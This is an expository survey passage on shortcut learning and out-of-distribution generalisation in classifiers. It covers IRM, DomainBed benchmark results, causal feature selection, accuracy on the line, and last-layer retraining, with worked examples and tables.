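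LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove the preference for a shortcut in a small network whose inputs are many random bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third bit agrees with the label in most examples. The weight on the third bit grows exponentially fast early in training. Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, they contribute less to learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. After training, accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on the rest, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

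The proof assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of bits grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays constant instead, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, in a separate group of units, without forgetting the shortcut. Methods that retrain only the last layer depend on both features being present in this way.

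The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost in bits,

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a digit rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and the digit rule is cheaper after that.

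More data can also make a network less robust. Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which each image carries a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predict the label better than the digit does, but the network has to memorise them, and the label each one indicates depends on the environment. As the training set grew, networks first relied on the digit and later switched to the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Arjovsky's argument that unlimited data would lead ERM to rely on shape therefore holds only if no complicated spurious feature predicts the label better than shape does.

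### Two skews in the training data

Simplicity does not fully explain why networks learn shortcuts. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks in which the invariant feature always predicts the label correctly and needs only a straight boundary, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Models trained with ERM often use the spurious feature even though they don't need it, which Nagarajan et al. trace to two properties of the training data.

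The first, geometric skew, affects the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Under standard conditions, training a linear classifier for long enough leads to this solution. Suppose a shape score is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background counts as 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among the many cows on grass, the lowest shape score is 0.5. Among the few cows on sand, the lowest is 5, because a small group is less likely to include rare, difficult cases. For camels the signs are reversed, so the score closest to zero is −0.5 among the many on sand and −5 among the few on grass.

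| Weights on shape and background | Size of the weights | Least typical cow on grass | Least typical cow on sand | New cow on sand with shape score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4, 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Both rules classify every training example correctly, but the second has smaller weights, so it is the max-margin classifier. It then misclassifies the new cow as a camel. In general, let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by shape alone, divided by the size needed to fit every example. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r. In this example r is 0.1, so that weight is at least 0.37.

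The argument depends on larger datasets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not prove it. They suspect that larger samples contain more difficult cases.

A further experiment shows that a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when it is not correlated with the label. Most photographs in a set of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

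Statistical skew arises from the training process, even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Suppose every cow has a shape score of 1 and every camel −1, and 90% of each are on their usual background. No animal is harder to classify than another, so there is no geometric skew. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, where every example has an equal influence. The 90% on the usual background increase the background weight and the other 10% reduce it, so at first it grows 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight.

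The exact solution for continuous training with an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss, shows how slowly this imbalance fades.

| Training time | Shape weight | Background weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never falls. The shape weight outgrows it, but more and more slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss does. The classifier still gets all four combinations of animal and background right. At time 10,000, the background value would have to be about eight times as strong as in training to change an answer.

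To test statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry, so any difference had to come from the training process. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

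For linear models on these simple tasks, the two skews together explain the failure, because without them the weight on the spurious feature goes to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes in deep networks and more complicated data.

### Matching predictions between groups

If a minority of examples breaks the shortcut, a method can use them to identify it, but they have to break it in the right way. Ahmed and colleagues coloured 80% of the training images of each digit with that digit's own colour and left all the labels correct. At test time, every digit had a colour that belonged to another digit. ERM scored 38.7% when the other 20% of training images had entirely new colours. It scored 97.6% on its own when they had the colours of other digits, because the same colour then appeared with several digits.

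For the harder version, Ahmed and colleagues first train an ordinary network for one pass through the data and use its bias to split each class into a majority and a minority group, so nobody has to label the shortcut. Their penalty, predictive group invariance (PGI), then compares the network's average prediction for the two groups within each class, which is a form of class-conditional matching applied to the predictions instead of the features.

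They also pasted objects cut out of photographs onto plain colours and pictures of real places. The table gives the accuracy when each object appears on a background that was paired with another class in training.

| Method | Coloured digits | Objects on colours | Objects on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.7% | 1.1% | 29.2% |
| IRMv1 | 55.2% | 2.1% | 28.8% |
| Group DRO | 79.2% | 43.2% | 31.8% |
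| Class-conditional MMD | 97.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% |
| PGI | 98.5% | 51.6% | 36.3% |

The gain from PGI was about 60 points on digits but only 7 on places, partly because the automatic split was 80% accurate on places, against 97% on digits. With the true groups, PGI reached 42.7%. It also lowered accuracy on familiar backgrounds from 81.1% to 75.0%.

IRMv1 helped only on the digits. It may have failed to help elsewhere because the labels contain no noise, so a network can bring its training loss close to zero. Yoshida and Slavakis proved that the IRMv1 penalty vanishes there.

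All these scores come from settings chosen on data that included shifted backgrounds. When Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings for the digits using only ordinary data, PGI's score fell from 98.5% to 58.2%, still well above ERM's.

### Using a shortcut without failing

A network can use a shortcut and still do well on new data. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows this for a classifier with two binary inputs, one invariant and one a shortcut. The errors in the two inputs are independent.

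If the invariant input is always right, regularised logistic regression still gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the invariant input, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. A model that uses a shortcut will therefore not necessarily fail. This result depends on having only four possible input combinations, all equally hard, which rules out geometric skew.

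If the invariant input is sometimes wrong, the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut once the shortcut is more accurate in training. Whether this does harm depends on the new environment. In Li's numerical example, the invariant input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time in training. In one new environment the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, so the classifier does worse than chance. In another the shortcut is right 85% of the time, so the classifier is more accurate than the invariant rule.

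Colored MNIST meets every condition for ERM to fail. An invariant predictor is 75% accurate, while the colour shortcut is 85% accurate in training and only 10% accurate at test. ERM would have been the better choice if colour had remained 80% accurate at test.

### What the designer decides

In these experiments, the designer chooses which feature stays invariant and makes the shortcut vary between training environments. IRM's result on Colored MNIST is therefore good evidence that a network can find an invariant feature when IRM's assumption holds, but not that hospitals or cameras differ in the way IRM requires. Small changes to the design can also remove IRM's advantage. In the two-bit version that Kamath and colleagues studied, changing the rates of label noise and colour errors made IRMv1 select a predictor that uses colour.

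*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports trials on images in which each label had two colours. IRM, run with its original code, did no better than ERM in any of them, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. One trial used four environments, each with a single colour per label. Another used two environments, in which each label's colours occurred in ratios of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label in every environment, so comparing environments could not have exposed it as spurious.

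*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) varies the type of shift by building three further versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the selection of images changes between environments, but the probability of each label given the complete image does not. The complete image, including its colour, therefore already satisfies IRM's constraint, so the constraint does not force the model to discard colour.

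Colour can be worth keeping even when its effect varies. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of the test in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that depends on the environment. A model that ignores colour in this version loses useful information, so the greyscale model, which is the ideal in the original test, would no longer be ideal.

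## Benchmarks and naturally occurring shifts

Real hospitals, cameras and drawing styles differ in ways nobody designed, so researchers also compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard datasets with fixed testing rules. On most benchmarks, ordinary training (ERM) does about as well as the methods meant to replace it. Either the methods do not help with real shifts, or the benchmarks do not contain the problem the methods address.

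### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, but they had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare algorithms under identical conditions. The first version contains seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST, with its planted colour shortcut.
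- Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle, from 0 to 75 degrees.
- VLCS, photographs from four older collections.
- PACS, which consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- Office-Home, everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs.
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, with one domain per location.
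- DomainNet, a larger collection in six styles.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms. Seven were ERM, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group DRO and four feature-matching methods: domain-adversarial training (DANN), its class-conditional form (C-DANN), CORAL and MMD. The other two were Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG, which uses meta-learning to train the model to generalise from some training domains to others.

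For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Researchers then choose one of the 20 combinations, and in domain generalisation they must do so without using data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for model selection.

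- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the network that is most accurate on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several networks with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and tests each on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average win, and a final network trains on all the training domains. This rule assumes that the training domains and the new one are random draws from a single population of domains.
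- Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on labelled data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they limited it to one check per combination of settings.

The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) under the first rule, averaged over the hidden domains.

| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
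|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 98.1 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |
| Mixup | 51.9 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MLDG | 51.6 | 98.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
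| MMD | 51.8 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | 51.9 | 98.0 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by a full point under any of the three rules. Most of IRM's one-point deficit came from DomainNet. On the camera traps, which are closest to the cow example, IRM was 0.7 points ahead, but its standard error there was also 0.7.

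ERM also beat the best earlier result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They add that other methods might improve with the same techniques, so the result does not refute the earlier work.

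A later version of DomainBed covered 14 algorithms. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises DomainBed as showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

Some newer methods beat ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average scores on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 81.1% for IRM. The best average, 87.3%, came from GMoE, a network that sends each input through only some of its parts. Its lead may come more from the architecture than from any invariance. IRM fell furthest behind ERM on sketches, scoring 71.1% against 77.1%.

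### Why model selection decides the result

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset that IRM's inventors designed for IRM. On this dataset, the model selection rule matters more than the algorithm. The next table compares Colored MNIST with the average of the other six datasets.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
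| Training-domain | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test-domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

IRM has a clear advantage only when the researcher may look at the hidden domain, and only on this dataset.

An average of 52% can mislead because it combines two very different situations. When the environment with reversed colours is held out for testing, colour predicts the label for 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. When either of the other two is held out, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then predicts the training labels only about half the time, so ERM does better by using the digit's shape, which gives 75% accuracy. One score of 10% and two of 75% average 53%, close to what almost every algorithm got.

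*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) confirms this pattern with a fourth environment. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the median when colour in the added environment correlated with the label in the usual direction, but the gap nearly closed when that correlation was reversed, even for the baseline algorithms.

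Training-domain validation fails in the hard case for the same reason as ERM. Both minimise average error on the pooled data, ERM by adjusting millions of weights and validation by choosing among 20 candidates. The validation images come from the two environments where colour predicts the label, so a network that uses colour scores higher on them than an invariant one. Even if one of the 20 IRM runs ignored colour, it would not be selected.

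Leave-one-domain-out validation keeps the environments separate, but Colored MNIST has only three. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each network trains on a single environment, so IRM cannot compare environments. When colour predicts the label in opposite ways in the training and validation environments, a network that learns colour in one fails in the other, and the best validation scores may come from settings under which it learns almost nothing. Accuracy would then be about 50% on two of the test environments and 10% on the third, averaging 37%, which is near the observed scores.

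Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. Choosing the objective and choosing the penalty weight λ both require an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. IRM came with an assumption for the objective but none for λ, so its success on Colored MNIST depends on information a developer would not have.

### Causal features chosen by hand

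The DomainBed results do not show whether the methods failed to find invariant features, or found them and gained nothing. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this ambiguity by selecting the features themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, in which each column has a known meaning, such as age or education. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and the domains are natural groupings of the data.

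Features were classified for each task by consulting published research and, for medical questions, a practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The "arguably causal" features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the outcome or for which causation may run both ways. Features that the outcome affects are anti-causal.

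In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because insulin can cause weight gain and a diagnosis changes how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all, and chose settings using data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature had the highest accuracy both in the training domains and in the new one, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the strictly causal features came last.

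The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop in only one, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Their lower accuracy therefore didn't generally come with the smaller drop that a defender of causal features might expect.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding even these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, though in two of the tasks they performed extremely badly there when used alone.

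On the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM, V-REx and similar methods, none of these methods did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction (ICP) on six tasks, and it returned a cause in only one.

Since some of the causal labels may be wrong, they repeated the analysis with single features added or removed, and with 500 random subsets per task. Only the ASSISTments task, which predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, produced subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill surely affects the pupil's answer, so this exception doesn't favour causal features.

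### Mild shifts and missing causes

These results are consistent with the theorems, which show that causal predictors are optimal against the worst possible intervention if the features include every direct cause and the rule that produces the outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt question how often data meet those conditions. They cite research on class sizes in which smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California, so the causal effect itself varied between places.

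The strictly causal sets are also very small. The two tasks based on intensive-care records have 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt class five as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. These models provide little evidence about whether causal knowledge is stable, because they contain so little of it. The larger sets are a fairer test. In 15 of 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy for models using these sets was indistinguishable from the drop for models using all features, so including the remaining features did not visibly reduce stability.

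Nastl and Hardt's explanation for their results is that, if every domain is a reweighting of the same population, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is correct when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail when they depend on the label, as in the earlier example where the share of cows rose from half to nine-tenths.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how large a shift must be before invariance pays. Their example, loosely based on skin cancer, has two causes and two symptoms:

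Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new domain, the means of both causes rise by t, and the first symptom, X₃, is t higher than before for any given Y. The second symptom's relation to Y does not change. The table gives the mean squared error in the new domain for linear predictors trained in the old one.

| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
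|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

Using all the features is best until the shift, t, reaches about 1.22 standard deviations of the noise. Using only the two causes doesn't beat using all the features until t reaches about 2.45, and a real shift could easily be smaller than that.

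The last row shows why incomplete causal sets are a serious problem. X₁ is a true cause, but a predictor based on it alone ignores the change in X₂, so it does worse than the full set at every t. ICP would choose this predictor if the training domains differed only in X₁. In the same situation, IRM, V-REx and group DRO would use the full set and gain nothing over ERM. For mild shifts or incomplete knowledge, this example therefore predicts the result that Nastl and Hardt observed, in which using all features worked best and causal methods were no better.

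Kostin and colleagues then allow the developer a few labelled examples from the new domain, so the problem is no longer domain generalisation. They prove that if two predictors differ in error by Δ in the new domain, on the order of 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to choose reliably between them, and that no algorithm can do it with many fewer. In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the first two rows of the table is about 0.08 at t = 1.5 and 0.83 at t = 3, so the smaller shift requires roughly ten times as many examples.

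Their algorithm first trains a model on the new examples alone and discards every candidate that is clearly worse. It then repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and drops those too far from the combination. The guarantee covers linear models and requires more new examples as the number of features grows. Large shifts favour invariance here because they make bad candidates easy to spot. The starting list of candidates may still have to be long. On single-cell gene-activity data, ICP accepted no set of genes, so Kostin and colleagues started from all 512 possible subsets.

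### Accuracy on the line

If many benchmark shifts are mild in this sense, a model that does better on familiar data should usually do better on new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution.

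WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice. In its satellite task, models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and classify land use in images from 2016 to 2018. Each model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. The wildlife task tests models on images from camera traps that supplied no training data. The tumour task tests them on tissue from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its samples differently.

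Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on a stretched scale that turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. In most of the plots, the points fell close to a straight line, as measured by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
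| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is usually below the diagonal, so models still lose accuracy on new data, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, changing the settings, the amount of data or the length of training moved a model along the line rather than off it. This would explain why careful tuning made ERM so hard to beat in DomainBed.

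The tumour task is an exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. Accuracy at the training hospitals would therefore give a new hospital almost no help in deciding which of these models to buy.

### When a benchmark cannot reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data is a warning about the benchmark. If a spurious feature did harm in the new domain, models that relied on it more would do better on familiar data and worse on new data. A strong positive correlation therefore suggests that the shift leaves the spurious features useful.

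Suppose a model classifies photographs of cows and camels, using the background for some share of them and the animal's shape for the rest. Shape gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, and background gives it 85% of the time in training.

| Share decided by background | Training accuracy | New domain, background right 82% | New domain, background right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
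| Half | 82.5% | 81% | 45% |
| All | 85% | 82% | 10% |

In the first new domain, accuracy rises with training accuracy, and a method that successfully removed the background would rank last. In the second, the ranking reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper on the same idea, states that a test is useful only if the non-causal correlation reverses in the new domain or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

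Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. But if test images from a new hospital also come largely from treated patients, relying on the tube improves the model's score there too.

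Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them. *Spawrious* (2023) had already made a similar criticism, based on how such benchmarks were built. In the satellite data, for example, the mix of labels differs inside and outside Africa, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being newer, so the correlations from training are not reversed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced DomainBed, wrote that in all of its datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain is probably uninformative about an image's label.

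However, the correlation is an imperfect diagnostic because it also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model in the example classifies half of its photographs by background, and the models differ only in how accurately they classify the rest by shape. Models that are better at using shape are then more accurate on every test set, so the points form a rising line even when the background indicates the right class only 10% of the time. In that case the shortcut greatly reduces every model's accuracy, but the correlation remains.

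A missing or negative correlation is ambiguous too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative. Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation broke down when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

Averages can also hide shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set. Because the examples were selected for this property, the result shows that the failures exist but not how often a user would meet them. Still, it means that models may rely on harmful shortcuts even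 when their overall accuracy under shift rises with their accuracy on familiar data.

### Refuted or untested?

The benchmark results are good evidence against the claim that replacing ERM with IRM or feature matching will usually improve accuracy on a new domain. They are much weaker evidence about whether removing a harmful shortcut helps, because a method that did so would score lower on most of the datasets.

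That penalty also appears in large models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models on mixtures with a growing share of misleading photographs. Accuracy rose on kinds of misleading cue not seen in training but fell on ordinary questions. A benchmark of ordinary questions would show only the drop.

Misspecified benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation. Colored MNIST has a shortcut that reverses in the test domain, yet IRM did not clearly beat ERM without access to that domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports similar results for shortcuts added to medical data. Domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the added correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

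Standard scores also do not show which part of a method fails. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose splitting the error into components. Pretraining makes the scores even harder to interpret. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether it accounts for recent gains. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated and may be too easy for large pretrained models.

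A fairer test would need a natural shift that reverses or breaks a correlation, several training domains in which that correlation already varies, and a selection rule fixed in advance. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the hospital's record system, because earlier research gives some reason to expect causal methods to help there. They place the burden on supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which the methods work.

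## What transfer learning shows about which features carry over

A benchmark score measures a network's representation and its last layer together. If the score falls in a new domain, the network may never have learned the useful features, or its last layer may have given them too little weight. Transfer learning can distinguish these cases. A researcher trains a network on one task, keeps its representation Φ, fits new layers on another task, and measures how much less accurate the result is than a network trained directly on the second task.

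### General and specific layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested feature transfer one layer at a time. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves, A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from a network trained on B.

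Copying one or two layers from A barely reduced accuracy. The first layer of such networks detects edges and blobs of colour, which are useful for nearly any photograph. Copying four or more layers reduced accuracy noticeably more, and the control shows two causes. At layers 4 and 5, even a network's own frozen layers worked less well, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and retraining the upper layers could not restore the match. At layers 6 and 7 this problem nearly disappeared, so most of the lost accuracy there came from features specific to the classes in A.

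The accuracy loss also depends on how similar the tasks are. It reached about 8 percentage points at the last copied layer when A and B were random halves, both containing cats and dogs, and 25 points when A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones. Even then, the copied layers worked better than layers with random weights.

A feature is general in this sense if it helps a network recognise other classes in the same kind of photograph. A grass detector could easily pass that test, so the result is evidence about transferability and doesn't show that the early features are invariant.

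Transfer can also help for reasons that have little to do with recognisable features. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, continuing to train all the weights on a new task. They cut the new task's images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. As the blocks got smaller, the relative gain from pretraining shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if the gain comes from reusing shape features, but it did not shrink for quick line drawings. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly when the blocks were single pixels, while networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically.

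Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. An improvement after full fine-tuning may therefore come partly from a better starting point for training, so freezing the representation gives a cleaner test of the features themselves.

### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used frozen features to find out what a network has learned when it relies on a shortcut. They called their method deep feature reweighting. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land.

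1. Train a network on the unbalanced data with ordinary training (ERM).
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features, using a small held-out set in which every combination of label and background is equally common.

The cows and camels example shows why this can work. In the pooled training data, shape is right 80% of the time and background 85%. Let s be 1 if the shape suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel, and define g in the same way for the background. If a positive score means "cow", the best last layer for the pooled data is

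1.39s + 1.73g

The background has the larger weight, so the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree and gets every cow on sand wrong. On balanced data the background is right only half the time, so the best last layer ignores it and outputs 1.39s. With Φ unchanged, that classifier gets 80% of the cows on sand right.

The table compares the method with ERM and with group DRO, which trains the whole network. It gives each method's accuracy (in per cent) on its worst group.

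| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | ERM | ERM with a refitted last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Refitting one layer did about as well as group DRO on three datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. The gain came with lower average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that usually helps.

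These results imply that the networks had often learned the invariant feature but weighted it badly. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this more directly by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

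That network had started from ImageNet weights, so it might have learned about birds during that pretraining. The finding also holds, with one exception, for small networks trained from scratch on pairs of stacked images, where an easy digit in the top half acts as the shortcut. When the digit always agreed with the label, these networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer still classified the bottom half well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but failed if it showed a photograph of a car or truck, the pairing researchers had earlier used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit disagreed with the label in even 1% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the photographs too.

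Retraining only the last layer is not sufficient for robustness to some shortcuts. When shown objects with the texture of something else, an ImageNet network classified them by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

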